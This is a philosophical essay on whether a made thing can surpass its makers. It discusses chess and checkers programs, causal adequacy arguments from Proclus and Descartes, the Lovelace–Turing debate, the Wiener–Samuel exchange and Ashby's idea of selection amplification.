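# Can a Created Artefact Be Superior to Its Creators?

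## What it means for a made thing to surpass its makers

Philosophers and theologians have long asked whether a made thing can be greater than its makers, and the question is now a practical one for engineers and computer scientists. People build cranes stronger than any builder and write programs that beat them at board games. Yet some argue that a made thing cannot surpass its makers, because a maker cannot give a product more than the maker has, a principle philosophers call causal adequacy. Much of the disagreement arises because "superior" can mean several things and because people don't specify which makers they are comparing the thing with.

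The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a modern version of the puzzle in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, on his blog The Technium. He uses "up-creation" to mean a process in which something lesser creates something greater. He observes that most made things fall short of their makers, as puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce. It seems natural to suppose that something is always lost in the making. The puzzle is where the extra intelligence would come from if people were to build minds greater than their own.

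Kelly considers two answers and likes neither. The first is that the extra ability comes from nothing. Evolution, a dumb process with death as its only test, produced human minds. Biologists can describe how it did so, but Kelly thinks this doesn't explain why it should happen at all. The second is that the intelligence was already in the universe and only passes through the lesser thing from a greater source. He groups Intelligent Design and various kinds of mystics under this answer. It removes the paradox, since the greater never really comes from the lesser, but he remarks that it doesn't help anyone who wants to program a computer.

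Kelly's test case is chess. A program that beats the world champion has to play better than any of its programmers, who are not chess masters. Kelly judged the record of such attempts "negative and bleak", with one promising exception, the 1997 defeat of the champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's Deep Blue. He discounted even this win. He held that Kasparov lost the second game mainly because one brilliant move convinced him that a human was hiding behind the machine, and concluded that an intelligence very like a human one had beaten Kasparov. He suggested that people may lack the ingredient needed to build a mind, just as a chimpanzee probably does, and as a frog could never write a program that catches flies.

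That pessimism reflects the chess machines of its time. Shock might explain why one rattled champion lost a game, but not why a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters, as Kasparov (2010) reported in *The Chess Master and the Computer* thirteen years after his defeat. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, by Collins, quotes a later book in which Kasparov wrote that machines will be better than humans at chess for the rest of history. Kelly also made the larger claim that nobody has evidence that humans could build *every* possible mind, either directly or through a chain of ever better machines. No chess result can refute that claim, but someone can accept it and still hold that people sometimes build things that outdo them.

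### What counts as an artefact

Kelly's examples include pots, calculators, sons greater than their fathers, and the armadillo, which he calls "vastly superior" to its single-celled ancestor. Only the first two are artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that someone makes intentionally and for a purpose. Wood shavings do not qualify because the carver did not mean to produce them, and a stick thrown for a dog does not because nobody modified it. Software is a candidate, and so is a trained AI model, because engineers produce it on purpose even though nobody writes its internal settings by hand. Domesticated plants and paths that people unintentionally wear into grass are borderline cases, and some anthropologists doubt that the distinction is worth making at all.

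The definition goes back to Aristotle, for whom a natural thing has its origin in itself, and a crafted thing in the form that already exists in its maker's mind. This may partly explain the appeal of Kelly's intuition. If the whole form of the pot is already in the potter's head, it is hard to see how the pot could contain anything more. But the definition requires only that makers have a purpose, not that they know everything the object will do or can do the same thing themselves.

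### Three claims in one word

When Kelly (2017) came back to the subject, he wrote that audiences most often ask him whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and humans go extinct. "Smarter" has a good deal to carry in that question, as "superior" does in the case of the armadillo. (A bacterium reproduces far faster than an armadillo, so the superiority must lie in some other respect, and Kelly mentions only "powers and abilities".)

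To say that an artefact surpasses its makers can mean any of three things, none of which implies another. The artefact is *superior in performance* if it does a stated task better than they do, by a stated measure. It goes *beyond foresight* if it has uses, behaviour or effects that they did not predict, whether or not these are improvements. It is *superior in worth* if it matters more than they do, morally or in some other way.

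A pocket calculator is superior to its designers only in performance. Kelly reckons that calculators are thousands of times better at arithmetic than the schoolchildren who use them, and they are also better at it than their designers. But nobody supposes that a calculator matters more than its designers, who intended it to outperform them at arithmetic and could check any single answer with pencil and paper.

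A chess program written by a poor player is a more interesting case. Shortly after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, by four games to two, Horgan (1996), in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, asked the machine's builders whether any of them had ever beaten it. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, recalled that his colleague Murray Campbell had once beaten its predecessor, Deep Thought, but said of himself, "Any cheap commercial program can thrash me." Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, had forecast that a machine examining a billion positions per second would play some 500 points above Kasparov's best rating, and that it might defeat him as early as 1992. They were wrong about the date, but they plainly expected to build something that played far better than they did.

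Deep Blue's builders foresaw its strength but could not have predicted its moves. When a press officer invited the team to explain some of its choices, Campbell told Horgan that this was hard, because each came out of a search of something like 20 billion moves, of which the machine printed only the main line. So a claim that an artefact is beyond its makers' foresight needs to specify in what respect, as does a claim that it is better than they are. The builders made no claim about Deep Blue's worth. Campbell denied that playing chess has any bearing on whether computers can think, and Kasparov later compared Deep Blue, which had beaten him, to a $10 million alarm clock.

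An artefact can also go beyond its makers' foresight by failing. Chess programs of the period looked ahead to a set depth and then scored the resulting positions. Suppose a program's search stops at the eighth half-move, just after it wins a knight for a pawn. If the opponent can recover the knight on the next move, the program does not detect this and plays for a false gain. Hsu and colleagues describe programs that, because of this "horizon effect", suddenly began to throw away their pawns and pieces, a form of suicide that they say even the weakest human players avoid. Programmers had not intended this behaviour, but it followed from rules they had written. Almost all later programs added a second search that follows captures until the position settles. Deep Thought's builders met a simpler unexpected failure before an exhibition game in 1990 against the former champion Anatoly Karpov.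 Defects appeared in the versions that ran on four and six processors, so the team fell back on two, and the machine blundered away a drawn position.

An artefact can also have surprising effects on the people who use it, and these can be mixed. Kasparov lists consequences of cheap chess software that he says nobody had fully understood in advance: children in countries with few coaches could play a top-level opponent at home, players became grandmasters at younger ages, and people began to play more like computers, which may or may not be an improvement, depending on taste.

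Finally, a made thing could, in principle, have greater worth than its maker without surpassing the maker in either of the other two senses. Someone who holds that a great poem matters more than its poet is not claiming that the poem does anything better than the poet, or that the poet failed to foresee how it would turn out. Whether better performance could ever confer greater worth is a separate dispute.

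### Better than which makers?

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote one of the first programs that improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. It needed eight or ten hours of machine time, and was given only the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features thought to matter in the game. Samuel did not specify how much each feature counted, or even whether it was good or bad.

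This is an *individual comparison*, which measures the artefact against a single maker. A program can beat its author and still be far from beating the best players, but people can easily read too much into such a result. In 1962 Samuel's program won one publicised game against a player named Robert Nealey. Retellings exaggerated the achievement until, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people wrongly believed that checkers was a solved game and researchers largely ignored it for over 25 years.

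In one sense, Samuel was not the only maker of his checkers program. The profile *Arthur Samuel* notes that he drew on checkers players' many volumes of annotated games, which distinguished good moves from bad. The builders of Deep Thought likewise collected 900 master games and adjusted the machine's scoring of positions until its preferred moves matched the masters' as closely as possible. If the people who played those games count as makers, surpassing its makers is much harder for a machine than beating Joseph Hoane.

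A *collective comparison* sets the artefact against all its makers working together, with their tools. In this comparison, the chess machine looks more like its makers' tool than a rival. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, described the match to Horgan as "one person using a brain versus many people using a tool". Hsu and colleagues had earlier ended their article by saying that a contest with Kasparov would show whether collective human effort could outshine the ablest individuals. Hoane compared the roughly 25 years of work the team had put in between them with Kasparov's 28 or so years of playing chess. On this description, the 1997 result is a victory of many people over one, which leaves open whether the machine surpassed its makers as a group.

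However, pooling people's efforts does not by itself produce a stronger player. When Kasparov played "the World" over the internet, 50,000 people voted on the World's moves. A handful of strong young players did most of the analysis, with some help from chess engines (programs that calculate moves), and kept the game competitive. But the mass of voters ignored their best advice at a key moment, and Kasparov won, as The Week in Chess recounts in *Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World 2025* (2025). Anyone comparing an artefact with its makers as a group therefore has to specify how the makers combine their efforts, as well as how many there are.

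The comparison also has to specify which tools people may use. If the tools include the artefact itself, people can always copy its moves, and they will do worse than it only when they overrule it wrongly. The question is then whether they add anything. In chess, for a time, they added a great deal. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, a post on the blog Los Thunderlads, reproduces a passage from Kasparov's essay about a "freestyle" tournament in which people and machines could team up as they liked. Hydra, a chess supercomputer of a kind that could beat almost any person playing alone, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who skilfully directed three computers at once.

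That advantage has since shrunk, perhaps to nothing. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move, allows the use of engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), then the new world correspondence champion, showed wins from earlier years that relied on ideas the engines of the day had missed, but he saw little left for a person to contribute beyond very long manoeuvres in locked positions. The next world final, which ended in August 2025, supports his view. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one of the players had died. The result shows that players with engines are now level with one another, but the final did not match them against an engine running alone, so we cannot tell from it whether they still add a little or nothing.

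### Selection and emergence

Kelly's first answer to his own question was evolution, which works by *selection*. Something generates variants, and a test determines which of them stay. People can use the same procedure. To set some of the weights Deep Thought used to score positions, its engineers gave a weight an arbitrary value, ran the program on every position in their collection of master games, and counted how often its move matched the master's. They then kept changing the value in whichever direction raised agreement, until agreement stopped rising. They had chosen the test but did not have to choose the final value themselves. The method was so slow that they used it only for a few difficult cases.

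People also use the term *emergence* when a whole does something that its parts do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes it as dependence combined with a degree of autonomy. For example, a tornado depends entirely on the air and dust that compose it, but someone can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers call a property *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. Whether any such property exists is controversial. A property is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their rules but people can in practice discover it only by running or simulating the system. This is the sense that matters most for machines. Deep Blue's choice of move is a fair example. Its builders wrote the rules, but their only practical way to learn which move the rules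 would produce was to run the machine. Because many processors searched in parallel, a second run from the same position might produce a different move.

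## The argument that a maker cannot give what it lacks

Kelly's hunch that a made thing falls short of its maker was, for some earlier philosophers, a matter of proof. Proclus, in *Metaphysical Elements*, a Greek work of the fifth century that Thomas Johnson translated in 1909 and that most scholars call the *Elements of Theology*, argues that whatever produces something is better than what it produces. His proof, the seventh proposition in the book, goes roughly like this:

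1. A product is better than its producer, equal to it, or worse.
2. It is not equal. A product that cannot itself produce anything lacks a power that its producer has, so it is worse. If products can produce in turn, then either each makes its equal, so that nothing in the world is better than anything else, or some product makes a thing unequal to itself. Such a product cannot be the equal of its own producer, because equal powers make equal things.
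3. It is not better. A producer that gives a thing its being also gives it all its power. A producer with that much power to give could have perfected itself first, and would have done so, because everything naturally desires the good.
4. Therefore the product is worse than its producer.

The claim that a producer could always have improved itself first is false of craftsmen. A short-sighted lens grinder can make a lens that shows him more than his eyes do, but he can't improve his eyes in the same way. Joseph Hoane could help write a chess program that would beat him easily, but he had no way to give himself its search ability.

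Proclus was arguing towards a single First Cause from which all beings proceed. He soon used the proposition to show that causes cannot run in a circle, because each thing in the circle would then be both more and less powerful than the others. A First Cause has to supply everything that its product is, whereas a potter supplies the shape of a pot but not its hardness, which comes from the clay and the kiln.

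### Descartes and the total cause

An Arabic abstract of Proclus's book circulated widely in the Middle Ages under Aristotle's name, so the thought was an old one when Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), gave it the form that philosophers now call the causal adequacy principle. His argument in the Third Meditation has roughly these steps:

1. Nothing comes from nothing.
2. An effect can get its reality only from its cause, so any reality beyond what the cause contains would have to come from nothing.
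3. Therefore the cause contains at least as much reality as the effect, either formally or eminently.
4. The same holds for ideas: the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents.
5. Descartes has an idea of an infinite and perfect being, and he himself is finite and imperfect.
6. Therefore something infinite and perfect caused that idea, and God exists.

A cause contains a quality *formally* if it literally has that quality, and *eminently* if it has it in some higher form. For example, a person with a hundred dollars in cash has the money formally, while a person who has no cash but could sell a house has it eminently. Descartes needed the notion of eminent containment because he believed that God, who is not made of stone, created stones.

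Descartes thought that the principle also applied to designs for machines. In his reply to the Dutch theologian Caterus, he considered a person who has the idea of a very intricate machine. The intricacy must come from somewhere, and Descartes suggested that the person might have seen such a machine, know a great deal of mechanics, or be clever enough to invent it unaided.

The wording of the principle doesn't support the conclusion that no machine can surpass its maker. *Descartes' Causal Principles* (Lee, 2004) quotes a translation in which the "efficient and total cause" must have at least as much reality as its effect. The efficient cause brings the effect about, and the total cause is everything that contributes to doing so. A maker is seldom the total cause of anything. For Samuel's checkers program, the total cause included Samuel, the IBM computer, the players whose annotated games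 he drew on, and the games in which the program practised. Anyone who argues from the principle that the program could not outplay Samuel mistakes part of the cause for the whole. The principle also doesn't rule out a machine surpassing its makers as a group, because the total cause includes their machinery and whatever happened during the practice.

It is also doubtful that skill at checkers is an amount of "reality". In the Third Objections, a set of criticisms that Descartes published with his replies, Thomas Hobbes asked whether reality comes in degrees, so that one thing could be more of a thing than another. Descartes answered that a substance is more of a thing than a mode (a state or property of a substance), and that an infinite substance is more of a thing than a finite one. This scale has very few levels, and it does not rank good checkers play above bad. Samuel and an IBM computer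 are both finite.

A defender could drop degrees of reality and require that a maker contain each excellence of the product. Samuel did not contain the program's skill formally, since the program beat him. Perhaps he contained it eminently, because writing such a program takes a higher ability than playing checkers. But if being able to make a thing counts as containing its excellences eminently, every maker contains the excellences of everything he makes, and the principle rules nothing out.

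### Flies, pebbles and the natural light

The Second Objections, which the friar Marin Mersenne compiled from theologians and philosophers, proposed a counterexample. The objectors claimed that flies, other animals and plants arise from sun, rain and earth, which have no life, and that life is nobler than anything merely bodily. They concluded that an effect can have a perfection that its cause lacked. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. If they do have one, he added, it came to them from elsewhere, and sun, rain and earth are not their adequate causes. He thought it irrational to doubt a principle made evident by the "natural light" of reason just because someone has failed to notice one of the causes of a fly.

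The example was poor biology, since flies come from other flies. But Descartes's reply has a cost. If he may add an unseen cause whenever the visible ones look too weak, no observation could ever count against his principle, and it can't help anyone predict what people are able to build. Faced with a program that beats its author, he could infer that the program had other causes besides the author. This would be true, and the program would still beat its author. (The cybernetician Ross Ashby later had a specific candidate for the missing cause, namely selection.)

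David Hume denied that any natural light shows us such things. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that nobody can work out what an object will cause merely by thinking about it. Adam, however well he reasoned, could not have inferred from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Nor can anyone rule out by reason alone that a falling pebble might put out the sun. Hume concluded that "nothing comes from nothing" is not a truth of reason either, and that people learn from experience what can cause what.

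A follower of Descartes can answer that Hume has shown only what we can imagine, and that people can imagine impossible things. That is fair, but the principle still needs positive support. Descartes argues that an effect's surplus reality would have to come from nothing, which treats reality rather like money, which a person must have before handing it over. Some physical quantities, such as energy, do behave like that, but skill does not, since a teacher who passes on a skill still has it afterwards, and the pupil sometimes ends up better than the teacher. Hume's argument leaves us to find out by observation whether makers ever produce things better than themselves.

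### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The best-known version of the argument about computers concerns instructions rather than degrees of reality. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in Delacroix, 2021, *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*).

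Whether Lovelace's sentence limits how well a machine can play depends largely on what "know how to order" covers. Samuel did not know how to order a computer, move by move, to play better checkers than he did, but he knew how to order it to adjust its own scoring of positions based on results. If that kind of order counts, her sentence is true of his program and sets no limit on how well it can play.

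Alan Turing took up Lovelace's note in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He restated it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him. He would hurriedly predict what a machine would do, make a mistake, and find that the machine did something else. He suggested that people who find this impossible wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He also wondered whether anyone could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by his teachers. If work cannot be original when it follows from what someone else put in, much human work may not be original either.

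Delacroix objects that surprise differs from origination. A rainbow can surprise someone without having originated anything, and a friend may prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. Turing's surprises were also trivial, because they came from mistakes in his own calculations, and mechanical devices have exposed such mistakes since antiquity.

Turing offered a better criterion in a 1951 BBC broadcast, which Delacroix also quotes. If a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than credit the originality entirely to the programmers. Delacroix finds this unsatisfactory too, because it judges originality only by what an audience could have predicted. An attentive mother can't predict everything her toddler will do, but she doesn't conclude that the toddler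 is original. The example weakens Turing's criterion less than it might, because he required the behaviour to be interesting as well as unforeseen, though he did not explain what makes behaviour interesting.

Delacroix argues that originating something involves trying to challenge other people's expectations while staying intelligible to them, which takes a grasp of shared norms that she thinks machines lack. Her test case is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its "move 37" in a 2016 game was one legal move among something like 10^170 possibilities. No expert had anticipated its value, and it led experts to revise widely shared strategic assumptions. Delacroix accepts this but holds that the experts did the originating, because they saw what the move meant for the game.

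That may be the right way to use the word "originate", though the experts had nothing to interpret until the machine had found the move. Whoever deserves the credit, the move was good before anybody understood why, so the objection does not change how well the machine played. If Delacroix is right about what Lovelace meant, a machine could originate nothing and still play better than everyone who built it.

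Turing's other reply, towards the end of the 1950 paper, was that people could build machines that learn. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing as an answer to Lovelace, not to the separate "mathematical objection", which draws on theorems about the limits of logic. This reply is better than the one about surprise. When a machine surprised Turing because he had miscalculated, it was still carrying out rules that someone had written. When a machine learns, people have written the rules for making changes but not the rules or settings it ends up with. Modern systems that learn from human work take this much further, but Samuel's program had already started an argument.

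### What Wiener and Samuel meant by "put in"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked what he took to be the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He wrote that people often inferred from this that a machine must always remain open to human interference. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this makes them both effective and dangerous.

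Wiener's evidence came from board games. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to such things as mobility and the value of pieces won or lost, and chooses the move with the highest total. A machine that learns periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those. Tricks that used to beat it may then no longer work. According to Wiener, such machines played only fair amateur chess, but in checkers they showed "a marked superiority" over the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. (Samuel had put it at eight or ten hours.) They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy throughout the game. Even so, Wiener concluded that they had escaped the completely effective control of their maker and showed originality in both their tactics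 and their weights.

Samuel answered in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he insists that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.

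Samuel's claim is consistent with his own program having learned to outplay him, because he counts something as "put in" if it follows from the instructions. In this sense, someone who types two fifty-digit numbers into a computer and tells it to multiply them has put the answer in, without knowing most of its digits. Samuel likewise put in his program's eventual weights when he wrote the rule for changing them, although the weights also depended on the games to which the rule was applied. He did not choose the weights or know in advance what they would be.

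Wiener was attacking the claim that designers will always understand what a machine is doing soon enough to stop it. He granted that people may never build a machine whose behaviour they could not comprehend "sooner or later", but "later" might mean years or generations after the machine had finished. A driver whose reactions are too slow hits the wall before he can brake, however well he understands cars. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose owner has it programmed for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Every instruction in that factory was "put in" by Samuel's standard, but this did not prevent the bankruptcy.

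The two men agreed about more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accepted that the program beat its author and that it did so by following rules a person had written. They still disagreed, in part, about whether to apply words such as "originality" and "intention" to a machine. Samuel withheld these words because of a belief about people. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and that human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. Someone who accepts that human choices also have causes could comfortably take the second option, and would then have no reason of this kind to deny originality to the machine alone.

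They also disagreed about how much danger there was, which the facts could in principle settle. Samuel's point that a machine does nothing until someone has instructed it does not answer Wiener's worry about speed, because the factory owner did instruct his machines. More than twenty years later, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears in Wiener's later writings largely unjustified. Commenting on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952, he praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession" of the later work. He endorsed the paper's view that the dangers of a machine are those of human stupidity in material form. He also remarked that computers had found their main use in storing and processing information, which Wiener had supposed to be beyond them. Samuel could therefore expect more of machines than Wiener once had and still hold that nothing came out of them that people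 had not put in. His verdict on the fears concerned the record up to 1981, while Wiener had been writing largely about machines that nobody had yet built.

### A game between creator and creature

In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface he signed in August 1963, Wiener puts the question in theological terms by asking whether a creator can play a significant game against something he has made. He reads the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost* as describing a game between God and the Devil for human souls. But in orthodox Jewish and Christian belief God created the Devil, who therefore seems to get all his power to act from his opponent.

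Wiener thought that only a fool would play against an all-powerful, all-knowing God, and the Devil is supposed to be subtle. If the conflict between them is real, God is not absolutely omnipotent and may lose. Wiener preferred to leave absolutes aside and consider limited creators, such as an inventor who plays checkers against a machine he has built. An omniscient being would find checkers as uninteresting as people find noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best policy. The inventor has no complete theory of checkers, so he can lose to his machine.

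The inventor also differs from God in that he is not the total cause of what his creature can do. Wiener describes a game-playing machine that scores a move by its effect on command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, with weights that might start at 9:4:4 or 10:3:2. After a run of games, the machine rates the weights by how the games turned out and changes them. It therefore absorbs part of what Wiener calls its playing personality from its opponents, who may not have helped build it.

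By this time Wiener accepted half of what Samuel had said. He wrote that it is true "in one sense" that the designer has built all the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but that the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. If the designer had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty in defeating the machine. This doesn't follow, because a person can predict every move that a perfect player of noughts and crosses will make and still never beat it. But Wiener didn't need the inference, since Samuel had left the program to find its own weights and had no list of the moves that would result.

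Wiener also reports that, after a day or so of working in, the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener thought it wrong to belittle this, because the machine had learned to win by a method that was in principle the same as a human learner's. Samuel, who said he had been no expert to begin with, then took further instruction in checkers, practised, and started winning again.

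## How selection yields designs that no designer had in mind

Some years before Wiener and Samuel argued about the checkers program, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, tried to explain in general how a machine could outdo its designer. His 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", used chess only as an example. An introduction to the paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected writings, connects it with the argument from design, which infers that God exists from the premise that no machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby denied the premise. If a machine can use information from its own experience, its surroundings also contribute to its design, so it can end up with more design than its designer supplied.

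Ashby's 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" sets out a mechanism and fairly states the opposing argument, that a device can select only what its designer made it to select and so can do no more than he can. Ashby thought this argument plausible enough to need a careful answer. Wiener attacked a similar view four years later.

### The stoker and the plumber

Ashby compared his critic to a medieval engineer who knew all about levers, cogs and pulleys. Such an engineer might well have said that no machine could amplify a man's power, because a machine worked by a man can never give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker with a shovel can keep every wheel in a factory turning, because the coal he lifts into the furnace burns and makes the steam that drives them. Both stages obey the law of conservation of energy, but lifting a five-kilogram shovelful by a metre takes about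 50 joules, while burning it releases more than 100 million. The engineer was right about levers but wrong to assume that all the work had to come from somebody's muscles.

Ashby proposed amplifying selection in the same way. A gardener can pick a sieve from the shed and use it to separate the stones from the soil, without picking out each stone himself. Similarly, in *selection amplification*, a designer uses his own small power of selection to choose something that then does most of the selecting.

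Ashby measured selection in bits to show that the second stage can involve more selection than the first. Choosing between two equal possibilities takes 1 bit, and choosing one from N possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which takes 1 bit of selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory that lists 50,000, so his 1-bit choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

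The extra 14.6 bits came from the directory, which someone at the telephone company compiled. The secretary would be helpless without it, just as the stoker would be helpless without coal. Selection therefore needs a source of information, but the critic, like the medieval engineer, counted only what the designer puts in and forgot what the device can draw on.

Ashby went further and identified intelligence with appropriate selection. This is more contentious, since a garden sieve selects stones reliably and nobody considers it intelligent. He also reckoned that a device that multiplied intelligence as much as an engine multiplies a workman's power would give its user an IQ of a million. This makes little sense, because an IQ score reflects a person's rank among other people and can't be multiplied. But his answer to the critic doesn't depend on either claim. A machine that selects better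 chess moves than its designer is superior to him at chess, whether or not there is more to intelligence than selecting well.

### A random source and a test

A device that selects needs something to select from, and Ashby thought this was easy to supply, because any random sequence contains every answer if it is long enough. His example was a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any one of 50, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or roughly 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby then treated the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits. He calculated that the molecules in each cubic centimetre of air produce the digits for the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

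Nobody credits air with knowing trigonometry, because it spells out false equations as readily as true ones. A child who doodles will also write a true equation now and then, among many false ones. When the child learns some mathematics, the false ones stop, and the child becomes, in Ashby's words, "not more but less productive". He concluded that people admire geniuses for the wrong thing. A kaleidoscope or a sheep's entrails can produce any number of new ideas, and a genius is remarkable for the ability to reject nearly all of them.

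Ashby's proposed problem-solving machine combines a random source of possibilities with a test that rejects failures. The designer has to specify the test but does not have to know which possibility will pass it. For a social problem, Ashby suggested, people might ask for an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family, and leave the machine to find an arrangement that met all three conditions.

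Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another through interlinked feedback loops, and four needles that showed its state. Ashby specified only that the needles should be stable at their central positions. A bystander could set the connections however he liked. If the needles did not then settle at the centre, another part of the machine kept changing the conditions inside the boxes, using settings from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. The table provided about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed.

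He also gave a general proof that two systems that affect each other can come to rest only in a state where each of them would rest. So if the designer builds one system to rest only when a certain condition holds in the other, the pair cannot settle until that condition holds. Ashby called this a "power of veto". The proof is sound, but it establishes only that *if* the machine settles, it settles on a solution. The machine might never settle. Ashby tended to assume that systems left to themselves go to equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an admiring entry in an online notebook, points out that this is an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through almost all their possible states indefinitely. Even a machine that is certain to reach a solution may take too long to be useful.

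### How long the search takes

Ashby thought time was the most serious practical objection, and he spent the second half of the paper on it. He imagined a problem whose solution has 1,000 components, with 100 options for each. If the machine can test only complete solutions, and each test shows only whether the whole solution works, it may have to try all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is 10²⁰⁰⁰. At one per second, this would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. Even a machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

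Now suppose the machine can test each component separately. It then needs at most 100 tests for each of 1,000 components, or 100,000 in all. At one test per second, it will finish in a little over a day.

A thief opening a combination lock faces the same difference on a smaller scale. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If it gives no sign until all four wheels are right, he may have to try every one. If each wheel clicks at the correct digit, he needs at most 40 tries. Selection is feasible when the test, like the clicking lock, gives some credit for a partly correct answer.

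Most real problems fall between the two extremes, and Ashby listed several features that make them easier to solve. He thought perhaps the most powerful was separability. A system often consists of parts that barely affect one another, so people can work on each part more or less on its own. Past experience sometimes shows roughly where solutions lie. Continuity also helps, because if a small change in a design makes only a small change in how well it works, a searcher can move from a fair design towards a better one without trying everything in between. Aircraft designers can rely on continuity for most purposes, though not near the speed of sound, where behaviour changes abruptly. Chess is less continuous, since moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a lost one. Ashby therefore thought chess a misleading test of what a mechanical brain could do.

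He was too pessimistic about chess, partly because he miscounted the possible moves. He supposed that each side had ten men, each with six possible moves, and counted the possibilities if White and Black each moved twice. He took the options at each step to be 6¹⁰, which gives 6⁴⁰ in all, and calculated that a machine checking a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. But chess players move one man at a time, so there are about 60 options at each step and 60⁴, or about 13 million, in all, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

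An experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues shows how much partial credit matters. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes it in a collection of researchers' accounts of evolution inside computers. Lenski's team used a system called Avida, in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. The team wanted to see whether the programs would evolve to perform EQU, a complex operation that determines whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Programs also earned rewards for simpler operations. About half of the populations evolved EQU, in different ways that used from 17 to 43 instructions. The team's 2003 paper in *Nature* reports that they ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it.

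The successful programs did not improve at every step. In several populations the line of descent to EQU included harmful mutations, and two of these cut the program's fitness in half before a later mutation made them useful. So selection can sometimes produce a complex feature through steps that don't raise fitness, or even lower it, provided that only a few such steps occur in a row.

### Whether randomness adds anything

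Ashby presented his mechanical chess player in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings where mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists and others argued about cybernetics. Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that a source of randomness adds no information to a machine, and that a systematic search through the possibilities would work as well as a random one.

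Both points are largely correct. Random numbers have no connection with the problem, so they contain no information about its solution. The homeostat shows that randomness is also dispensable. Ashby took its settings from a printed table that was fixed before the machine started, and any other list covering the same combinations would have worked. A random order does have one modest advantage, because a systematic order may happen to leave all the good possibilities until last.

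Neither objection undermines Ashby's conclusion, because the information the designer lacked comes from the test. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to open a four-digit lock whose combination everyone has forgotten. The machine tries numbers in order from 0000, with no randomness, and stops when the lock opens. It then holds the right combination, about 13.3 bits of information that the engineer never had. That information came from the lock, which stayed shut for every wrong number and opened for the right one. Ashby made this point explicitly in a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, where he held that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

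A chess program that tests moves by applying the rules is a slightly different case. The designer knows the rules, and they already determine which moves win, so strictly speaking the trials add no outside facts. They reveal consequences of the rules that he had not worked out and perhaps never could. This difference doesn't affect whether the machine can outplay him.

### Selection without a designer

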